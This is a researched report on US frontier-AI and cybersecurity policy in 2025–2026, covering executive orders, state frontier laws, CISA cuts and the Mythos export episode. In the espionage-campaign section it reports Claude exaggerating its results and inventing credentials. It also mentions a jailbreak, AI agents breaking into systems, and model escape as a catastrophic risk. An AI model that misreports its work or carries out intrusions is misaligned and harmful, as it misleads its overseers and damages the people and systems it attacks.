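# Cyber defense and frontier AI regulation under the Trump administration, 2025–2026

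## The 2025 starting point: deregulation and the AI Action Plan's cyber measures

AI models can now find flaws in software and write the code that exploits them. Since January 2025, the administration of President Donald Trump has had to decide whether to treat this as an ordinary cybersecurity problem that moves faster or as a reason to regulate frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Cybersecurity responses, such as patching systems, warning their owners and pursuing attackers, apply to defenders, vulnerable systems or attackers, not to the company that built the model. A frontier model rule is a binding legal duty on the developer, such as testing, reporting or getting approval before release. Officials can also use a voluntary arrangement, in which they ask a developer to take a step such as handing over a model early for testing, and the developer can refuse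 without legal penalty.

Official language is often unclear about whether oversight is mandatory or voluntary. A promise that the government will evaluate frontier models, for example, could mean either. In most cases, readers can tell the difference by checking who bears the duty, whether it is binding, and whether it applies before a model's release or only after harm.

### What a frontier model rule looked like

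The United States briefly required some AI developers to report to the federal government. President Joe Biden created the requirement in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defense, and told the secretary of commerce to require ongoing reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showing an intent to develop one.

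The definition covered large general models that could perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples were automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets, helping with weapons of mass destruction, and evading human control through deception. A model with such abilities met the definition even if it had safeguards, such as refusing to help hackers.

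Companies had to tell the government about any training under way or planned, and how they secured it. They had to disclose who owned and held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its output) and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, and what they had done about those faults. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, issued guidance on such tests, the reported results had to include any testing of a model's ability to discover vulnerabilities and develop exploits.

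Pending a better definition from the Commerce Department, the reporting duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. A cluster of that size, running at full capacity, would take about twelve days to reach the threshold for a general model.

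This passes all three tests because the duty fell on the developer, was binding, and began before release, even before training. But it covered only reporting. Biden set no passing grade for the red-team tests and gave no official the power to hold a model back, so a company could report alarming results and release the model anyway. The order also contained many cybersecurity responses. Agencies had to assess how AI might expose critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would do wide harm, such as power, water, banking and hospitals. The Defense and Homeland Security departments had to try using AI to find and fix flaws in the government's own systems.

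Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on the first day of his new term. Three days later, on January 23, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", calling for the country to keep its dominance in AI and directing officials to write a plan for doing so. No federal reporting duty replaced the one in Order 14110.

The administration gave its reasons in that plan, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It said Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", so it objected less to the reports themselves than to what might follow them. The plan also cited Vice President JD Vance's February 2025 speech in Paris, in which he warned that onerous regulation would unfairly benefit incumbents and could paralyze a promising technology. Both points reflected the race with other countries. The plan argued that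 whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits.

It is debatable how well these reasons apply to a reporting duty. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations spared small companies, so the argument about incumbents barely applies. The concern that regulation would expand is stronger, because Biden had left the Commerce Department free to change the threshold and had told officials to take steps toward making AI security guidelines mandatory in critical infrastructure.

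### The Action Plan, passage by passage

Trump's advisers published the AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. Lawyers at McDermott Will & Schulte described its contents as "nonbinding policy goals" in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), and the White House itself called them recommendations. The plan assigns tasks to federal agencies. Companies or anyone else would have new duties only if an agency later imposed them under its own powers.

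The passage on "onerous regulation" deals with other regulators. The Office of Science and Technology Policy was to ask businesses which federal rules hindered AI, and the Office of Management and Budget was to work with agencies on revising or repealing such rules. For states the lever was money. Agencies with discretionary AI funding were to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funds where the state's rules might make the funding less effective. This compels no state to repeal anything; a state with a strict AI law simply risks losing grants. The White House added that Washington should leave "prudent" state laws alone, without explaining how to tell a prudent law from a burdensome one. With Biden's rule gone, state legislatures were the likeliest source of new frontier model rules, so the funding threat bore on frontier models even though the passage has no word about them.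 (In December 2025 Trump went after state AI laws more directly, by executive order.)

In the AI Action Plan's passage on critical infrastructure, the White House expected AI models to become more useful for both cyber offense and defense as they got better at coding. It noted that many infrastructure owners have little money and hoped that adopting AI defenses would protect them. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was to set up a center for sharing AI threat information and issue guidance to companies on AI-specific vulnerabilities, while agencies were to pass on the flaws they knew about. The passage assigns these tasks to the government and none to developers of frontier models, and utilities may ignore the guidance.

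"Secure by design" means building protection into a system from the start instead of adding it later. The White House wrote in the AI Action Plan that all AI in safety-critical or homeland security uses "should entail" such systems, which should also be able to detect drops in performance and attempts to corrupt their data. But the plan assigned the follow-up tasks to the Defense Department, which was to refine its own AI frameworks, and the director of national intelligence, who was to publish an AI assurance standard for the intelligence agencies. A private hospital that buys an insecure AI tool would not violate the plan. Shaun Ee of IAPS, a think tank, still welcomed the emphasis, because the software industry spent years putting features ahead of security and AI might avoid repeating that. CyberScoop recalled in July 2025 that critics of an earlier round of voluntary security commitments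 saw them as a pinky promise from technology companies in place of regulation.

Under the AI Action Plan, NIST was to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries on standards and equipment for incident response teams. The White House also wanted AI added to the incident response playbooks of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defense agency inside DHS. The requirements in the new playbooks would apply to the government's own security chiefs, who would have to consult AI and privacy officials.

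The passage of the AI Action Plan closest to a frontier model rule says that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". Its examples begin with cyberattacks, ahead of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The plan assigns the study of these risks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within NIST that tests AI models. CAISI was to evaluate frontier systems "in partnership with frontier AI developers". Participation is voluntary, so a developer that declines breaks no law, and a bad result triggers no duty to fix, delay or disclose anything. The plan also does not specify that testing should come before release.

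The AI Action Plan justifies the tests on the grounds that American companies lead, so the risks in their models preview what foreign adversaries will soon have. Evaluation is then a kind of intelligence gathering, which does not require the power to stop a release. In a passage on open models, the plan calls the decision whether and how to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer". The White House therefore named cyberattacks as a possible frontier model risk in July 2025 but responded with evaluation and information sharing, neither of which obliges a developer to do anything. The closest the plan comes to imposing a condition on frontier developers is a political requirement that the government buy language models only from companies that keep them "free from top-down ideological bias", which matters only to companies that want federal contracts.

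The AI Action Plan does propose compulsory measures in its biosecurity section. It recommends that every institution with federal research funding use only suppliers of made-to-order genetic material that screen orders and verify customers, with enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The duty would apply to research institutions and, through them, to their suppliers. For AI models, the section only repeats, word for word, the earlier instruction that CAISI and the national security agencies build evaluations.

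There is a decent case for treating biological and cyber risks differently. Someone making a pathogen has to obtain physical material, and the supplier can check the order, whereas someone using a hacking model places no such order. But this is also an argument for frontier model rules, since the company that serves the model may be the only party able to check anything before the attack.

### The AI-ISAC

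The AI Action Plan proposed a new institution, the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) are membership bodies, usually one per industry. A bank or water utility that spots an attack sends the center details such as a malicious address, a sample of code, or the flaw the intruder used. Analysts compare these with what other members have seen and send out a warning, ideally before the attacker reaches the next victim. The center also exchanges information with the government, but it depends on what its members choose to report.

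An AI-ISAC would be the first to serve a technology instead of a sector. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that it would probably help AI companies share information about threats and brief the government, so that agencies could quickly alert businesses to sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware or vulnerabilities in AI models. Such a center is attractive because AI developers can spot misuse of their models in records that banks and utilities can't see. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing center, was unconvinced that this required a new body. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* credited the White House with appreciating threat sharing but favored using the existing centers. The health sector, for example, would want to hear about an AI-assisted attack on a hospital through its usual channel.

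Progress on the AI info-sharing center was slow. More than six months after the plan, CISA's head of cybersecurity, Nick Andersen, described only an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Andersen told reporters that a draft memo was circulating among agencies, with more than one option open and no timeline. The stated reason for the delay was to get the design right, so that companies would not feel the need to set up a parallel group later. No report of a launch seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The government did build a voluntary clearinghouse that year for software flaws that AI discovers, which the law firm Wiley describes in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

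### CISA and the sharing network

Threat sharing requires the recipient to have staff with time to read what comes in. In April 2025, *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) reported a plan to cut about 1,300 people from the agency, including about half its full-time staff. *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far* (Geller, 2025) reported that roughly 1,000 people, close to a third of the workforce, had left by early June. The Action Plan, which gave DHS new cyber tasks, came out seven weeks later.

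The president's 2027 budget proposal would go further. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) put the proposed cut at up to $707 million and 766 full-time jobs. Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, reported a proposed cut of $700 million and possibly 900 layoffs.

The administration justified the cuts in its May 2025 budget request by saying that CISA should return to its core mission of defending federal networks and critical infrastructure and drop its work on misinformation, which the White House called censorship. A source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the agency's name reminds the president of Chris Krebs, the former director who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. Neither explanation had much to do with AI, but the cuts still affected the people who were supposed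 to handle AI threats. CISA's chief AI officer left in 2025, and the agency had not found a replacement by May 2026. An industry source said that companies had trouble working out whom to share threat intelligence with.

It is harder to say how much defense the country lost. Some experts doubted CISA's effectiveness even before the cuts, and Democratic lawmakers conceded that little is known about the effects when they asked the Government Accountability Office to study them (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). The agency has since started to rebuild. Andersen, by then acting director, planned more than 300 hires, and about 250 candidates were waiting for clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). CISA's role does not appear to have grown so far, since the agency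 is absent from the president's new AI task force (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

State and local governments also lost federal funding for their own information-sharing center, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which the nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs. CISA ended the funding in the fall of 2025 and presented the change as a new model in which the agency would help states and localities directly with grants, free tools and advice. Eight months later, the center had lost dozens of states and more than ten thousand local jurisdictions that could no longer afford its services, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding*. Its managers say the remaining members still supply enough data for good threat intelligence. In September 2026 the nonprofit began a pilot in which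 state and local bodies use OpenAI's technology to look for vulnerabilities. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) noted that many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees.

The forum for talks between officials and infrastructure companies also lapsed. DHS disbanded the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council in early 2025, and CISA unveiled a successor only at the end of June 2026 (WaterISAC, *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration*, 2026). In November, Representative Bennie Thompson, the Democrat in line to chair the House Homeland Security Committee, was still promising to make sure that the successor is "eventually up and running" (statement to Starks, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, 2026).

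The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 underpins all these bodies by protecting companies from some liability when they share cyber threat data. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, judged in March that the administration's approach to AI cyber risk "relies heavily" on the voluntary collaboration this law makes possible. Congress has kept the law in force with short extensions, although FDD (2026), another think tank, called for a long-term renewal in February. The current extension expires on December 11, 2026, the same day as the stopgap funding for DHS, including CISA.

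## The order against state AI laws and the first AI-run intrusions, late 2025 to spring 2026

In July 2025 the AI Action Plan warned that frontier models might soon help with cyberattacks. Four months later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported such a case. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group. The hackers had used Claude against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People still picked the targets and approved the main steps.

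Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention. But it found that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made up credentials, so the hackers had to check its work. Some outside experts wanted more technical detail, and others questioned how far the model had depended on human expertise, according to CyberScoop's *Congress calls on Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese Claude espionage campaign*. Even if Claude did much less of the work than Anthropic estimated, a foreign state would still have used a commercial American model in real intrusions.

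### How officials responded

The White House does not appear to have commented publicly on the campaign. Nick Andersen of CISA treated it as a familiar problem, telling a podcast that the basics of defense still applied but that attackers could now work at greater scale and speed, as Kauffman reported in *CISA executive warns OT sector*. His advice was for defenders rather than the companies that build the models. He advised operators of industrial equipment to keep people involved and to consider carefully how much control to give automated systems. He also wanted companies to report suspicious activity early instead of leaving it in legal review for months, and thought that renewing the 2015 information-sharing law would help.

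The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify at a December 17 hearing on AI, quantum computing and the cloud. The committee's Republican leaders noted that the hackers had succeeded even though Anthropic had strong safeguards and reacted quickly. They did not say in the committee's letter whether they saw this as an argument for stricter rules or as evidence that rules about safeguards would not have helped.

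Senators Hassan, a Democrat, and Ernst, a Republican, sent six questions to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director (Hassan and Ernst 2025). They asked when Anthropic had told the government, which agencies were investigating, and whether the hackers had targeted federal agencies or contractors. No frontier model rule required Anthropic to report misuse of its model to the federal government, and Biden's had not required it either.

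Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote that AI would "destroy us" unless regulating it became a national priority (Axios, *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here*, 2025). Carrier Management (2025) reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and an advocate of open-source models, criticized Murphy's post. LeCun suspected that companies were using alarming research to get open models regulated out of existence.

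Open models are a problem for frontier model rules. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* argued for both paying for better defenses at places like hospitals and schools and strengthening the safeguards on models. But Anthropic could cut the hackers off only because they were using a proprietary model whose activity it could see. A group that runs an open model on its own machines escapes that monitoring. Requiring developers to monitor for misuse would catch some attackers but push the more careful ones toward open models, many of them made by Chinese developers that American rules don't bind.

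### The order of December 11, 2025

Four weeks after Anthropic's report, Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws, which the administration had been trying to stop for most of the year. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Senators turned the moratorium into a condition on broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 in July to drop it. Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill and failed.

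Greenberg Traurig, in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025), described the order's goal as federal supremacy over state AI regulation. A president can't achieve that alone, because preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, requires a statute or a regulation that an agency has the authority to issue. Courts can also strike down a state law as unconstitutional. Trump therefore told federal agencies to work against state AI laws through lawsuits, funding conditions and new federal standards, and asked for a preemption bill.

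The lawsuits come first in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Trump suggested two legal theories and left room for any other that the attorney general found convincing:

- **Interstate commerce.** Courts read the Constitution as barring states from discriminating against commerce with other states, or burdening it too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. This has limits. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales although most of the farms it affected were elsewhere.
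- **Existing federal regulations.** A state law has to give way if it conflicts with a valid federal rule. For frontier models this was a weak theory in December 2025, because the repeal of Biden's order had left little for a state law to conflict with.

The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include at least the laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and those that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

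Under the order, states with a listed law were to lose access to federal broadband funds for purposes other than building networks, as far as federal law allowed. Agencies also had to consider placing conditions on their other discretionary grants. A state could meet those conditions by not passing a conflicting AI law, or by signing a binding agreement not to enforce one while it received the money. The Action Plan had told agencies to take a state's AI rules into account, and the order specified terms they could offer.

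The order also gave tasks to two independent regulators. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had 90 days after Commerce published its list to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to issue a policy statement explaining when a state law that requires changes to a model's truthful outputs conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices.

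Finally, Trump told two White House advisers to draft a federal law that preempts conflicting state laws. They were not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), on a state's own purchase and use of AI, or on "other topics as shall be determined". These exceptions apply only to the legislative proposal, so they don't stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or Commerce from listing one. Catastrophic risk and cybersecurity are not among the named exceptions, although the advisers could add them under "other topics".

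### Whether the order responded to cyber risk

Despite the timing, there is little evidence that Trump was reacting to the espionage campaign. The order never uses the word "cyber", and its stated concerns are the cost of 50 different regimes, ideological bias and states regulating beyond their borders. Mayer Brown, in *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025), listed the order alongside the AI Action Plan and the repeal of Biden's order, both of which predate the campaign.

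The administration's quarrel with Anthropic was also older. In October 2025 David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and crypto, accused the company of "fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Trump then gave Sacks's office a role in almost every step of the order. A draft that leaked in November singled out California's new frontier law and dismissed its concern with catastrophic risk as speculative, but the signed version names only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

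The administration dealt with AI-assisted hacking in a separate document, the White House's seven-page *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), released on March 6. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026) lists the strategy's priorities as influencing adversaries' behavior, streamlining cyber regulation, modernizing federal networks, securing critical infrastructure, promoting technology and AI innovation, and building the cyber workforce. The White House promised to protect the systems and data centers that AI models run on, and to use AI agents to defend networks and disrupt attackers.

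Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy for America and Related Executive Order* (2026) listed the strategy's main shifts as including faster adoption of AI for network defense, a more aggressive stance toward attackers, and lighter regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) found more continuity, with each of the six pillars mirroring earlier government policy. The White House responded with cybersecurity measures and set no testing or reporting duty for the developers of frontier models, four months after one of them had described its own product breaking into government agencies.

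### The frontier laws within the order's reach

The order threatened state laws that address cyber risk, though that was not its subject. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, reduce it, and keep outsiders from stealing a model's weights. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment.

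SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as a cyberattack that the model conducts without meaningful human oversight, expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, or the model's escape from its developer's control. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

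The espionage campaign probably would not have met this definition, because human operators approved the main steps and nobody has reported damage close to $1 billion. SB 53 would require a company like Anthropic to assess the risk of a far worse attack and publish a summary, but it would not have required a report on this campaign.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order. She and legislators had agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law. When the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has happened. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.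 Legislators had originally wanted to bar the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final act does not include that ban. Both laws regulate frontier models, but neither lets a state official block a model's release.

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a summary of the risk assessment with each new model. Commerce could list the law on the theory that it compels speech. That theory has some support, because in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content. But even after a listing, developers would still have to publish the summaries unless the task force sued and persuaded a judge to block the requirement.

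Funding conditions could work faster. If California agreed not to enforce SB 53 in return for grants, the law's disclosure duty would remain, but violations would go unpenalized because only the attorney general can seek a penalty. The FCC could instead adopt its own disclosure standard and claim that it overrides California's, but it would first have to show that it has authority over AI models at all. The FCC provision is the only part of the order that might lead to a federal rule for frontier models. The FTC's policy statement applies least well to SB 53, because publishing a risk assessment does not change what a model tells its users.

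### What followed

The Justice Department first moved against a state AI law on April 24, 2026, when it asked to join a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had filed against Colorado two weeks earlier, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The state's law required disclosure and steps against discrimination from those who build or use AI for decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring.

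The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's AI law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it would make companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes by race and sex, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, called the intervention the latest move in a long campaign against state regulation. The argument is hard to reuse against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which don't address race or sex. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), a court paused enforcement of Colorado's law, and a replacement bill would drop the mandatory bias audits and disclosures and start in January 2027.

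Other parts of the order moved slowly. Commerce had not published its list when Jenner & Block (2026) reviewed the Colorado case in a May newsletter, two months after the deadline. The broadband penalty depends on that list, and the FCC's deadline runs from its publication. No federal lawsuit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act seems to have been reported by early December 2026.

States can also act against a frontier developer under laws that aren't about AI. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over break-ins by its models that summer, accusing the company of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and obstructing the state's investigation (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable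 Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes instead of SB 53. An order aimed at "State AI laws" is poorly suited to blocking suits under general statutes like these, which apply to any business.

### One national standard, or none

The White House sent Congress its legislative recommendations on March 20, 2026. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI and from penalizing developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. It advised against creating a new federal regulator for AI. It also wanted national security agencies to have enough technical skill to understand frontier models and to consult their developers about the risks. If Congress agreed, federal law would override the core of SB 53 without imposing an equivalent duty on developers.

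The case for a single national standard is still serious. A model is the same product in every state, and a company that has to satisfy 50 legislatures may end up following the strictest. Trump's order emphasizes the cost to start-ups. That concern is fair for state AI laws in general but weak for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose main duties fall on companies with large revenues. New York had also made a deliberate effort to match California. The order leaves out a better argument, which is that Washington has intelligence on foreign hackers and classified testing facilities that a state emergency office lacks.

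Critics object that the administration set out to remove the country's only binding rules on frontier models before there was anything to replace them. The objection applies much more strongly to the March recommendations, which would end state rules on development and leave the government relying on consultations that companies could decline. It overstates the order's effect, because SB 53 stayed in force throughout 2026.

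Congress could preempt state laws to give developers a single standard while also regulating frontier models federally. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. By early December, Congress had passed neither this draft nor any of the frontier AI bills that followed in the autumn.

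## Claude Mythos and the June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity

In April 2026, a month after the White House released its cyber strategy, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the general public. The company reported that the model could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications without human help. A public release would have given attackers and defenders access to these capabilities at the same time. Anthropic instead gave the model to about 50 organizations through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and patch flaws in their own software first.

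The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give another 70 organizations access to Mythos, citing national security and doubts about whether the company had enough computing power. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported in early May that officials were also discussing whether to require the Pentagon to safety-test models used by federal, state and local governments.

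### The draft that Trump would not sign

By mid-May the White House had a draft executive order under which developers could give the government access to their most cyber-capable models up to 90 days before release. On May 20 it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air.

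Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the draft and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, recount that David Sacks, by then the former AI and crypto adviser, had called the president that morning without other officials knowing. Sacks reportedly told him that some in the industry worried a voluntary review could become a de facto licensing system. Some observers believed that Elon Musk had also lobbied against the draft, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*.

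The objections had some merit. A company that took part would release its models later than a rival that did not. Ninety days is a long time in an industry where, as one policy analyst pointed out, developers had recently released six models in three months. Officials would also help choose which companies got a model early, and those left out might be less prepared for new attacks. Frazier and Rozenshtein, both law professors, thought these drawbacks were acceptable. They argued that without an agreed process the government would still seek access to models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case.

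The president's supporters were split as well. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to revive the order, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling officials that models would keep getting more powerful and that the White House couldn't put off an order forever. Trump approved a new version on the night of June 1, after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone, and signed it in private the next day.

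The final order shortened the government's window to examine a model from 90 days to 30. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the text nearly identical to the leaked draft. Both versions let developers refuse, so the dispute had been over how long the government could examine a model.

### What the order contains

Most of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is addressed to federal agencies. In the opening section, the White House promises not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" and commits the government to working with industry on security.

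Section 2 covers the cybersecurity response. It gave the Defense Department (which the order calls the Department of War) and the committee that oversees national security systems 30 days to "prioritize" cyber defense by taking "appropriate and expeditious action", wording so loose that almost any action would satisfy it. CISA, which got more specific instructions, also had 30 days to issue binding directives to civilian agencies and to help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI-enabled defenses, including access to the most capable models where appropriate. The budget office was to look for grant money for AI tools that detect vulnerabilities, and the personnel office was to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

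The same section created the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. When several companies point AI models at the same widely used software, they waste effort finding the same flaws, and the volunteers who maintain that software may get more reports than they can handle. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. Trump put the Treasury in charge, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. Frazier and Rozenshtein found the choice of the Treasury hard to explain, except perhaps by Bessent's large role in AI policy after Mythos.

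Section 3, which covers frontier models, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers, develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, had already signed agreements with frontier developers to test models before release, but the order moved the key judgment to an intelligence agency and based it on a classified threshold.

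Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This stops officials from citing Section 3 as their authority for such a requirement, but doesn't ban one. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws.

Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It relies on existing laws against hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud, and creates no new crime. It is another cybersecurity response because it directs prosecutors to act against attackers.

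### One model's path through the order

If a developer trained a model that could break into well-defended networks, Biden's order would have required the company to report the training run and its red-team test results. Trump's order does not require the company to tell the government that the model exists.

A developer may ask officials whether its model is a covered frontier model. Officials would then run the classified tests and share the assessment "as appropriate", so the developer might learn the result but little about the reasons for it. If the model meets the threshold, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. It may also work with officials to select trusted partners, such as a bank or a software maker, to receive the model early and strengthen their defenses.

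The order counts the 30 days back from the release to "other trusted partners", though WIRED and several other outlets described them as a period before public release. Public release comes later, and the order does not specify how much later. Just Security pointed out this gap and argued that trusted partners might keep privileged access indefinitely. A developer that sold widely on day 31 would break no rule, though it might disappoint the officials it had been working with.

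A developer can decline at any of these stages without penalty under the order and still release the model. Section 5 creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that takes part could not use the order to sue if the government kept testing past the thirtieth day. Taking part also does not stop another agency from restricting the model under a different law, which is roughly what happened to Anthropic ten days after the signing.

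### Two models held back

Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use on June 9, with safeguards against hacking requests. On June 12 the Commerce Department told the company it needed an export license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or the newer Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company shut off both models for everyone.

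In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration and found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. This is the company's account, and it is partly a guess at the government's reasons. Anthropic also reported that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. If so, the company received a compulsory order even though it had cooperated voluntarily.

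The directive's legal basis was shaky. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce relied on a power to notify a single company that it needs a license. The regulation it cited concerns military-intelligence uses by certain countries, yet the letter covered nearly all foreigners. Commerce also treated use of the model as an export, although a customer who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model's weights or source code. Under Commerce's earlier guidance, potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology. The government's best reply is that users could copy the model through distillation, which means training a new model on a large number of its answers. But the essay notes that export rules exempt some software that a skilled person could reverse engineer, so the possibility of copying may not be enough. A company challenged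 the directive in court on June 23.

Commerce first allowed release to specific trusted partners, then dropped the license requirement (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026; Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The requirement lasted 18 days. Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision beforehand and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

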